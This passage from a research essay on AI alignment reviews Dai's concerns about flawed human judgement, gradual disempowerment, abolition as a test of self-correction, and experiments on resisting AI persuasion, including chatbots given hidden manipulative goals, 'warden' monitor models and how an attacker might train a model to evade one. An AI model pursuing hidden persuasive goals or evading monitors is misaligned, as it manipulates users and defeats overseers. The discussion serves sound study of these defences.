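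If Storr is right, rival groups do criticise each other's values, as the theory of self-correction requires, but the winners may just be better at gaining status. Dai feared that most people would use an aligned AI to compete for status too. Someone who asks it to make him more moral might partly want fewer doubts about what he already believes. An AI trying to do what he wants might then remove doubts that could have led him to change his mind. Dai also wondered what would happen when everyone, including moral philosophers, has an AI adviser to help them compete for status. He applied the argument to himself, admitting that his own community, which rewards careful, sceptical thinking, must look as absurd from outside as any other group with strange standards.

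One commenter replied that most people's real values include some concern for others' happiness. Dai answered that this concern has often been too weak to stop people committing atrocities in the name of morality, and the commenter agreed. The commenter later added that real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status games change only what people claim to value. If so, moral fashion would be much less worrying. But the theory was new to Dai, and when he asked for reasons, the commenter offered only a few links and some related ideas.

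Competition for status can also spread good values, which is a separate weakness in Dai's argument. If opposing cruelty becomes admirable, people who don't care much about the victims will still oppose it to be admired. Status competition therefore makes the direction of change uncertain, but it doesn't show that the change is usually for the worse.

In an interview, Forethought asked Dai whether a good future requires people to converge on the same philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Elsewhere, Dai considered whether institutions could structure public debate so that better arguments win over time. He objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack either the ability or the philosophical training to reflect on their values well. He thought a solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing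 enough for everyone to accept. Ngo's liberal rules require much less agreement, because people can keep disagreeing about values indefinitely as long as no group can permanently impose its answer on the others.

### Problems that institutions can't see

Self-correction also depends on someone noticing the error. In late 2025, Dai divided AI safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, and illegible ones, which are obscure, difficult or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or to let others release it, while they can see that a serious problem remains, but they may go ahead if they can't see it.

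Dai concluded from this that solving a legible problem can do harm. Suppose an AI system has two dangerous flaws and its developers understand only one. While that flaw remains, they hold the system back, which gives researchers time to discover the other. Once they fix the flaw they understand, they release the system with the other still in it. Dai thought it was usually better to work on illegible problems, and that making one legible was almost as good as solving it.

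This directly challenges Shah's expectation that people will see problems in advance. Shah's argument could be sound for every problem people can see and still leave out some of the most serious ones. But Dai's remedy also relies on self-correction, because explaining a problem to leaders does little good unless they respond to problems they understand.

Several commenters doubted that visible problems delay releases. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people under pressure readily overlook even problems that are easy to understand. If these commenters are right, Dai has less reason to fear that fixing visible problems will speed up releases. But the theory of self-correction would then be weaker than Dai suggested, because people may not act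 on an error even after open criticism exposes it.

Another objection was that people should distrust any argument against making a straightforward improvement. Dai replied that people who build more powerful AI could defend their work with the same principle, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable. He also took an objection from Christiano's earlier work, that researchers may need to solve a visible problem before they can tackle a hidden one. For instance, learning to control today's chatbots may teach them skills they will need for much more capable systems. This objection seems right in many cases, and it weakens Dai's advice about what to work on, but not his point that institutions tend to miss what they can't understand.

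### Institutions that no longer need people

Citizens can vote out a government, and they can also put pressure on it by stopping work, refusing to fight or avoiding taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about what happens if AI makes these other kinds of pressure irrelevant.

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's large social systems as "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting. Another is that the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A company that starves its workers loses them, and a state that ruins its people eventually has no one to tax or to staff its army. Even the cruellest regimes in history depended on people in this way, so people kept some influence over them, and the regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually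 collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing human work with AI, one task at a time, would gradually end this dependence, even if no AI rebelled. They would count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a government may tolerate criticism and accept losing an election partly because it can't function without the people who would object if it did otherwise. The theory of self-correction tends to leave out this dependence, which they say is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has directly tested their prediction.

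Political scientists have long argued that governments with plenty of oil money answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's reduced dependence on taxpayers. Norway's government still needs Norwegians for nearly everything else, however, so its example is weaker evidence about a state that needs people for almost nothing.

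One reply to the paper is that aligned AI would increase people's influence as well. A citizen whose assistant can read every budget and draft legal challenges would be much harder to ignore. Christiano similarly suggests that aligned AI could compete on a person's behalf. This works if people's assistants are roughly as good as those of governments and large companies. It also depends on officials still having to respond to a well-drafted challenge, because an assistant can help people use the power they have but can't by itself make an institution need them.

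A second reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, whoever did the work. These legal rights matter, and many retired people already live on property and pensions without working. But laws last only while the people able to change them have some reason not to. In the case of pensioners, they have a reason because pensioners vote and the country depends on the work of pensioners' children.

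Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will hand over so much to AI. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring machines. They expect market forces to drive this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but think the resulting accidents will discourage this. Their argument addresses unreliable AI, but it is weaker when AI does its job well, because a company then has no commercial reason to keep people involved, and the loss of human influence doesn't appear in its accounts.

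According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegating work to AI may reduce people's influence if they come to depend on it and lose any practical way to contest or replace the systems. By this standard, a society could delegate a great deal and remain safe as long as people could still take the work back. Ngo similarly suggests that the powerful should try to make weaker people more able to act for themselves, rather than try to make them better off. A duty to empower people is harder to fake than a promise to help them, which conquerors have often made to the people they conquered and never kept.

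Dai is less hopeful. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that the economics of advanced AI may inherently favour the concentration of power, and that there may be no good solution. He worried that a movement to solve this and similar problems would be overconfident unless it admitted early on that it might fail without a long pause.

### Abolition as a test case

Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Every step of the theory played some part.

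Open criticism came first. Thomas Clarkson, who helped found the main abolitionist society in 1787, interviewed sailors in slave-trading ports and collected evidence of conditions on the ships. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. Supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions in 1792, and hundreds of thousands of people stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Some critics also had interests of their own. Merchants who imported sugar from India, for example, resented the protection Parliament gave Caribbean planters.

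Then progress stopped for more than a decade. War with revolutionary France made reformers look dangerous, as Buchanan and Powell's theory would predict, and the public campaign largely collapsed. Parliament did not end the slave trade until 1807. Ending slavery itself took another generation, and three events near the end were especially important. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica in the winter of 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the tiny constituencies that had helped protect the planters in Parliament. The election that followed brought in many members who had promised to support emancipation. Even then, Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

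In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign to particular groups, especially the Quakers, and to the loss of the American colonies, after which opposing the slave trade offered Britons a way to recover their moral standing. On this account, status competition helped bring about a great moral improvement. The main alternative explanation is the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Caribbean slavery was in economic decline and Britain could afford to give it up. Many later historians have rejected this because the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it.

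If MacAskill is right, free debate and replaceable leaders made abolition possible without making it likely. Slavery had existed for thousands of years in societies of almost every kind, and Britain had a free press and an elected House of Commons for about a century before a large campaign against the slave trade began. Reversibility also allows good changes to be undone. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802. A defender of self-correction can fairly answer that the end result was still right, and that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere. But a society that takes centuries to correct a moral error must stay able to correct it for that long.

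The table considers how AI might have affected each part of the process. The effects are possibilities, not findings.

| What abolition needed | How AI could help | How AI could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people could publish | A small group could search shipping records in days | Planters could fill the press with convincing false testimony |
| Critics with a reason to persist | Poor campaigners could afford expert help | Each side's assistant could tell its members that they are already right |
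| Leaders whom voters could replace | Voters could check a candidate's record and promises | Leaders could identify and divide their opponents |
| Laws that Parliament could repeal | Officials could plan a safer transition | Dependence on a system could make its removal too costly |
| Resistance by the people harmed | Scattered groups could coordinate | Automated surveillance and force could make rebellion hopeless |

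AI seems most likely to strengthen the gathering and sharing of evidence, although it could also make evidence less trustworthy. Its greatest threat is to resistance. The revolt in Jamaica mattered because planters needed the people who rebelled, and because Britain had to pay soldiers and risk their lives to keep those people enslaved. A ruler with automated workers and weapons would face neither problem. Voting would still put pressure on him, but enslaved people never had the vote, and Anderson's account depends on people without formal power finding another way to make others listen.

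AI might also create victims whose testimony is much weaker evidence than Equiano's. Readers could trust his account of slavery because he had lived through it and nobody had designed him to write it. If an AI system described its own suffering, that would prove little, because developers train such systems on human writing and can also train them to deny suffering. Dai thinks solving the problem of AI welfare may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have failed to reach after centuries of open debate. Until they do, critics of a campaign on behalf of such systems would have no reliable way to tell whether it was as justified as Clarkson's or completely mistaken.

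## The reply that people can learn to resist manipulation

Societies can take generations to correct a moral error, so it would help if individuals could learn to resist manipulation. Shah hoped to train these weaknesses out of the people who supervise AI, but Christiano pointed out that nobody can replace ordinary users with trained supervisors. A company can choose a few careful people and train them for months, but any protection for users has to work on people who may give it only a minute's attention.

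### Warnings, inoculation and labels

The simplest protection is to warn people in advance. This relies on what the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called persuasion knowledge, people's understanding of how and why others try to influence them. A shopper may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she learns that he earns commission. She then sees the compliment as a sales tactic and starts to wonder what he has left out.

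Inoculation adds practice in resisting manipulation. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that people who meet weakened versions of opposing arguments develop defences against later persuasion. McGuire's experiments protected particular beliefs, but many newer programmes teach people to recognise misleading techniques, in the hope that they will notice the same technique on any topic. In one field trial, researchers ran 90-second videos as YouTube adverts, showing about 5.4 million users examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Among users who answered a test question within a day, those who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points more likely to identify the technique.

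Labels require even less effort from people, since they only tell readers that a machine wrote a text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which such labels did not reliably reduce the text's influence. This isn't very surprising, because a label identifies the author but not the motive, so it gives the reader little persuasion knowledge.

### How large the effects are and how quickly they fade

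Psychologists usually report these effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the existing inoculation experiments and found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). People also became more resistant to arguments that the treatment had never mentioned, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* calls "umbrella protection". In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the forewarning experiments and found that warnings generally made people more resistant once they heard the message. Before hearing it, people sometimes moved towards the speaker's position, perhaps to avoid feeling gullible afterwards.

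*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made misinformation less credible to people, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.36. If credibility ratings are normally distributed, the average inoculated person found misinformation less credible than about 64 per cent of untreated people did. But inoculation did not clearly make people less willing to share it.

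These effects are modest, and many come from tests that told people what to look for. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that someone who can name a technique in a test may not notice it while scrolling. Inoculation helped much less in a social media feed, as their title indicates.

The effects also fade. In five experiments published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written messages and videos could still protect people after about a month, while the effects of games wore off sooner. Reminders made the protection last longer. A month of protection might be enough for an election campaign, but someone who consults an AI assistant every day for years would keep needing reminders, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often.

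### A short warning about AI persuasion

Most of this research concerned human persuaders or fixed messages. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning against chatbots on 3,208 Americans. Their paper, a September 2026 preprint, has not yet been peer reviewed.

The four-sentence warning said that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It said that they make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

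In both experiments, participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot, and then rated their views again. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial position. For people who started between 40 and 60, it argued for a randomly chosen side.

In the first experiment, 1,992 participants discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed it to use facts with some participants and emotional appeals with others. They measured participants' views by combining answers to four questions about housing with a choice between two charities that might receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.81 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.89.

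In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen political questions, on subjects such as gun purchases, the death penalty and the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero. Another group got the same warning and was also told which side the chatbot had instructions to argue for. The reduction in that group was 3.50 points, so the extra information made no detectable difference.

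Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings protected people against political persuasion in particular.

The warning reduced movement by about half when Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions as percentages, but by 2.06 points when they averaged them in points. Half of the average movement without a warning, which was 8.42 points, would be about four points. The two averages differ because they give different weights to topics on which people moved a lot and topics on which they moved little. The 8.42 is also an imperfect measure of persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time, which looks like persuasion here because the chatbot argued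 against their starting position. If this accounts for some of the movement, the warning may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

Orchinik and Rand chose political questions that mostly have reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Participants saw the warning just before the conversation and answered again right after it, so the experiments don't show whether the protection would last even a week.

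### What a percentage cut leaves behind

About half of the shift remained despite the warning, and this remaining shift would grow if AI became more persuasive and the warning cut its effect by the same percentage. Suppose someone rates a proposal at 40 out of 100 and will vote for it if their rating passes 50. A chatbot would raise their rating by 10 points without a warning. A warning that cuts the shift by 48.1 per cent reduces it to 5.2 points, so their rating rises to 45.2 and they vote against. If a later chatbot is twice as persuasive, the same percentage cut leaves a shift of 10.4 points, so their rating rises to 50.4 and they vote in favour.

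The warning now prevents 9.6 points of movement instead of 4.8, but the warned person ends up slightly more persuaded than an unwarned person was by the earlier chatbot. Whenever a warning cuts persuasion by about half, one doubling in the chatbot's persuasiveness is enough to cancel the benefit.

The percentage may not stay the same, either. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an eBook to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When the chatbot had instructions to promote these books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In that group, 55.5 per cent still chose one, and the difference could have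 been chance. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so the warning and labels removed only about 14 per cent of the choices above that level.

The difference may be because the political participants already had opinions to defend. Someone looking for a book usually hasn't decided which one to read, and may not mind that a book is sponsored if it sounds good. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so people lost little by choosing them. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, most people who had kept their book instead of taking a dollar still wanted it.

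Answering a new moral question may be more like choosing a book than discussing the death penalty, because few people have an earlier position to fall back on.

### Discernment or suspicion

Someone who rejects everything will look perfectly protected in an experiment where every message is misleading. To find out whether training has improved his discernment, the ability to tell misleading messages from ones he ought to believe, researchers have to show him both kinds.

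The misinformation studies are fairly encouraging about this. In the meta-analysis of 42 studies, inoculation made false information less credible and accurate information slightly more credible (*d* = 0.20 for accurate information). But some studies have found that inoculated people become more inclined to call any statement false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for this by testing people on true and false statements from both sides. A version of the training that emphasised accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), but did not improve their judgement of the other kinds of statement.

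The evidence on AI is less clear. Fan and colleagues had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or play a game as a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated example answers and chose between responses to earn a higher score. They also saw how a model can learn emotional appeals and personalised persuasion. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated reason, and the third recommended hotels while favouring one of them.

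The game reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent, with an interval from 4 to 65 per cent. That would lower an even chance of giving in to about 37 per cent. The reduction appeared in all three scenarios, though the study was too small to estimate the effect in each one precisely. Because the reduction extended to the charity appeal, it looks like general suspicion.

Fan and colleagues found signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave the charity an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54 in the other group. They gave the chatbot whose only goal was to get money an average of $43.18, compared with $60.82. But these averages leave out everyone who refused. If the game put off people who would have made small donations, the average donation would rise even if nobody had become more generous.

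Orchinik and Rand didn't test discernment, because every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade. After reading the warning, people might have resisted a fair summary of the evidence just as much. The small change in their trust in AI is a reason to doubt this, but it doesn't replace a test with an honest chatbot. Orchinik and Rand say future research should examine persuasion for good causes.

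Researchers can measure discernment only if they know the right answers. They can sort news stories and climate claims into true and false before a study begins, but nobody can do the same for disputed moral arguments. So even excellent results on misinformation wouldn't show that people had become better at judging moral advice.

### AI helpers that flag manipulation

People might resist manipulation better if a second AI watched the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with a chatbot's help: which of two candidates to hire, which investment fund to choose, which business strategy to pick, and how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the four tasks, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the conditions added a "warden", another AI model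 that read the conversation and could send the person private advice. The warden could not block or change what the chatbot wrote.

The chatbot achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the chatbot. In hiring, the warden's benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Wachowiak and colleagues also found that the warden had a drawback when the chatbot was honest. People with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision that the chatbot was helping them towards. In hiring, for instance, the warden tended to misclassify ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person.

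Whether the 35-point benefit outweighs this loss depends on how common manipulation is. If 50 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, a warden with these results would prevent about 18 bad decisions in those 50 and lose about 82 good decisions in the 950 honest ones. The two numbers would be equal if roughly one conversation in five were manipulative.

Counting decisions this way exaggerates the harm, because handing a stranger access to every file on a computer is worse than being too careful with an honest assistant. Some of the decisions also shouldn't count as losses, since users who refused the honest coding assistant full access to a folder often offered it the files it needed. Still, a warden that runs all the time has to recognise honest advice much more reliably than one that people switch on when they are already suspicious.

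Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed kind of help, an interface called DISARM, which labelled chatbot replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open a label to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, without knowing that it had instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. Those without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who had them.

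The labels worked even though people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages and showed no resistance in about 40 per cent. But the study had no honest chatbot for comparison and no later measurement of people's beliefs.

DISARM also had information that no ordinary user would have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan stating which tactic it would use, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues largely failed to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.352 to 0.486 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI model's labels scored only 0.010 to 0.106 when compared with the researchers' labels.

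### Dai and Shah on counterarguments

Another kind of helper would answer manipulation with counterarguments. In an exchange with Dai about philosophical persuasion, Shah said he hoped a person's AI could recognise philosophy designed to persuade, or at least present the other side just as persuasively.

Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to tell such philosophy from honest work that happens to be very convincing. He also thought persuasive counterarguments might make matters worse, because people might stop sending arguments to a friend for fear that his AI would talk him into the opposite view.

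Shah then described a more restrained AI helper. It might not know that someone had designed a letter to persuade its user, but it would know of good counterarguments that the letter left out. It could say that the letter looked one-sided and suggest reading the other side. It could also tell the user that a different letter would have convinced him of the opposite, and ask whether he still wanted to read this one. Shah accepted that this would fail if the letter also persuaded the AI and the AI knew of no counterarguments, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

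Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments as well as bad arguments. An AI good at finding persuasive material could find counterarguments to almost any position, including a correct one. It would then give its warning every time, so the user would learn nothing from it. A user who read the counterarguments might believe those instead.

This objection is strong against a helper that looks for whatever will persuade its user, but weaker against one that looks for errors. A helper that finds a false statistic, or a sponsor the writer didn't mention, gives the user something he can check. In philosophy there may be nothing comparable to find, and the user has to judge for himself whether a premise is plausible.

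Shah thought the problem deserved much less attention than alignment. He agreed that if the corresponding risk from misaligned AI was 10 per cent, his figures implied about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe that solving AI persuasion alone would have prevented. Such a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI for persuasion, AI to be better at persuading people than at defending them (or people to decline the defence), and the damage to be extreme. He said that after a similar amount of discussion he could probably list 10 to 300 other risks that seemed as plausible. He called his numbers "very fake". Dai thought the risk from misaligned AI was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion. They therefore disagree partly about whether defences against AI persuasion can keep up with it.

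### Whether attack is easier than defence

Dai thinks defence can't keep up, because a manipulator can measure his success and train an AI to do more of what worked, while a defender has no reliable test for telling manipulation from honest discussion.

The experiments support Dai's claim that an attacker can easily measure quick decisions. Orchinik and Rand recorded opinion changes within minutes, and Salvi and colleagues only had to see which book each person chose. A company could collect similar results from millions of conversations. Lasting changes in values are harder to measure because the attacker would have to follow people for months and work out whether they meant what they said.

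Secrecy can also make manipulation less effective. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intentions, people's accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent, on a measure that gave zero to anyone who noticed no bias. But the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent. That was still well above the 22.4 per cent who chose one when sponsored books were placed near the top of ordinary search results.

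The evidence about detection is mixed. Dai would predict the failure to identify tactics in the DISARM study. The wardens are evidence against him, because they protected people while working only from the conversation. In 14 simulated scenarios where AI models took the place of users, the manipulator succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden. A weak warden reduced this to 13.5 per cent and one as capable as the manipulator to 10.8 per cent, so the weak warden provided most of the benefit. Wachowiak and colleagues found that individual AI models were poor predictors of how people behave, but the results with real users were in the same direction.

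The results probably differ because the wardens had an easier job. They only needed to detect that something was wrong, while the DISARM researchers wanted to identify the chatbot's exact tactic. The wardens' scenarios also had fairly clear right answers. For example, recommending a high-fee fund to someone who wants the best return is bad advice, and another AI can detect this without a theory of manipulation.

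Defenders can also create their own test by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, so that they know which of its conversations are manipulative. They can then train a helper to flag those conversations and stay silent during honest ones. Dai's argument doesn't account for this kind of test, which lets an AI learn to defend against hidden goals. But an attacker with a copy of the helper can train his own model against it, by rewarding the model whenever it changes someone's mind and the helper stays silent. Both are easy to check. The manipulators in the warden study were ordinary models following instructions, so its results don't show how well a warden would do against a model trained to get past it.

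None of this helps much with Dai's honest assistant, which has no hidden goal to detect and uses no trick that an inoculated user would recognise. Researchers could train a helper to flag the assistant's mistake only if they already knew that its argument was wrong. Dai's claim is therefore much stronger for sincere but mistaken moral arguments than for scams or bad investments.

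## The reply that flawed judgement is a political problem

Many people think that flawed judgement is a matter for politics and that engineers shouldn't decide which moral arguments are mistaken. Some say that engineers have no right to judge other people's values. Others say that harmful influence comes from companies and governments that gain from it, so the remedy is to restrain them. Another common argument is that propaganda, polarisation and addictive products are older than AI and need the same remedies as before. These arguments are independent of one another.

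### A request for more devotion

Suppose Ruth volunteers for an animal-rights group. Lately she has missed several meetings and begun to doubt that the group is right to oppose all medical experiments on animals. She asks her AI assistant to make her more devoted to the cause. The assistant could probably do a lot, such as sending her a moving story every morning, answering each doubt as it comes up, and suggesting that she see less of the friends who make her waver. Ruth asked for this, and nobody is deceiving her.

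In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things that an AI could align with. The list is general, but each item suggests a different response to Ruth.

| What the AI aligns with | What it might do for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Make her more devoted by any means that works |
| Expressed intentions | Ask what she means, which may only be that she wants to stop missing meetings |
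| Revealed preferences | Help her leave, since her behaviour suggests she would rather be elsewhere |
| Informed preferences | Work out whether she would still want this if she knew the best case for medical experiments |
| Interests | Protect her health, friendships and independence, whatever happens to the cause |
| Values | Help as far as her own or her society's moral standards allow |

Gabriel finds problems with all six. For example, people's behaviour reveals their addictions as well as their wishes, and people who have had few opportunities often learn to want little. A fully informed person can still want something cruel. He prefers a set of principles that leaves people free to direct an AI within moral limits, though someone then has to choose those principles.

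### Who may judge a person's values

Gabriel argues that the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical", because the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He thinks no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth, since each either has implications that most people find unacceptable or leaves too much undecided. But his main argument would hold even if somebody did find the true theory. Reasonable people would still disagree about it, and evidence and argument alone would probably not persuade them. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. If engineers built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology, they would be imposing it on everyone who reasonably rejects it.

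Gabriel later applied this argument to intent alignment. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), he and Keeling object to AI that follows human intentions and to AI that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless. They say that neither standard gives enough guidance when an AI deals with many people in many settings, or enough weight to the need to justify the AI's behaviour to the people it affects. In Ruth's case, these people might include her friends and patients waiting for new treatments. *Desired behaviors* (2025) adds that the usual justification for the helpful, honest and harmless standard is circular. Researchers at Anthropic wrote that the three words "seem to capture the majority of what we want from an aligned AI", which doesn't explain why anyone should want those things.

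The main alternative to a fair procedure is to let the people with the best judgement decide, which philosophers call epistocracy. Jason Brennan defends a version of it for governments in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that citizens have a right to competent decisions, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. David Estlund argues against epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others, but denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. Reasonable people can also dispute who the experts are. If Estlund is right, an engineer who correctly believes that Ruth's devotion is a mistake would still need a further reason to be entitled to act on that belief.

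Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask how well this argument applies to AI. They think its best version concerns coercion, as when an assistant refuses to let its owner buy meat. But whether the owner is coerced depends on her alternatives. A vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers if they can shop somewhere else, and an assistant with strict rules doesn't coerce its users if they can easily switch to another. Experts could therefore decide an assistant's values without coercing anyone, as long as people can choose between assistants with different values.

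This resolves Ruth's complaint if her assistant refuses to help, since she can find another that will. But it does nothing to solve the human safety problem, because if Ruth wants fewer doubts, she will choose the assistant that removes them.

Experts could also try to justify their choices with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. An expert gives each moral view a probability, multiplies it by the action's score on that view, and adds up the results. Suppose she gives 60 per cent to the view that people should shape their own commitments, on which helping Ruth scores +10. She gives 40 per cent to the view that nobody should help to close another person's mind, on which helping scores −20. Refusing scores 0 on both views. Helping then scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the assistant should refuse. If she gave the first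 view 70 per cent and the second 30 per cent, helping would score 7 − 6 = +1, and the assistant should help. Gabriel objects to such methods because the expert would still have to justify her probabilities to people who hold different ones.

### Fair procedures and unreliable voters

Gabriel suggests three ways of finding fair principles. People could look for principles that different cultures already share for their own reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they wouldn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views, for instance by discussing and voting.

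Human rights would rule out the assistant preparing Ruth for violence, but they don't settle whether it should argue her out of her doubts. The veil of ignorance gives more guidance. Someone who might turn out to be Ruth, her worried sister or a patient waiting for a treatment would probably want the assistant to help Ruth keep her commitments without hiding the other side from her. But Ruth's group would want the choosers to consider that they might turn out to be a laboratory animal. The group and its opponents already disagree about whether to include animals, so the procedure can't begin until someone has taken a side on that question.

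People can use the veil in practice. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), McKee, Everett and colleagues report five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle to govern an AI assistant that would help a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to choose a principle that favoured its worst-off members. This is encouraging evidence about sharing benefits fairly, but the studies didn't cover how participants thought an assistant should influence what people value.

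Condorcet's jury theorem is a well-known mathematical argument for voting. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right. A majority of 1,001 voters will then be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance, the figures fall to about 26 and 2 per cent, so adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

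If Dai is right that people judge badly in unfamiliar conditions, asking more of them a new moral question could make things worse. AI could also weaken the theorem's other assumption, that voters judge independently. If 10,001 voters all take their view from the same assistant, the majority is little more likely to be right than a single voter. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although there are versions with weaker ones. They add that the theorem assumes moral questions have right answers, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for democracy that starts from doubt about whether they do.

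Gabriel accepts that whole societies can be wrong. Because past societies accepted serious injustices, he thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality. He wants any procedure for choosing principles to handle widespread moral error, but he doesn't explain how it would.

A defender of fair procedures can answer that the procedures were never meant to guarantee the right result. Engineers have flawed judgement too, and there are fewer of them to notice each other's mistakes. This is a good reason to deny engineers the final say, but it doesn't show that the public will judge well, so the human safety problem is as large as before.

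Daniel Bashir finds Gabriel's focus on procedures reasonable but objects that Gabriel largely leaves out who would control them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that any vote has rules about who takes part and how, and that some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules. People might also agree only on principles too general to regulate an AI, and whoever fills in the details would again be imposing their own values. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favour combining expert judgement with public input, along with safeguards against any one AI becoming the standard that everybody has to use.

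### Who profits from influence

Dai, who published a list of problems in November 2025, hopes to make obscure problems clear to the people in charge. The top commenter on the list no longer thought this would help, arguing that the people building AI don't want to build aligned AI and wouldn't use even complete solutions to the deepest questions about ethics and philosophy. The commenter said an aligned AI would politely decline to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with junk, so a company selling one would fail. The commenter wanted outsiders to reduce these companies' power through social disapproval, protests and lawsuits, and to spread AI more widely through open research and open-source models.

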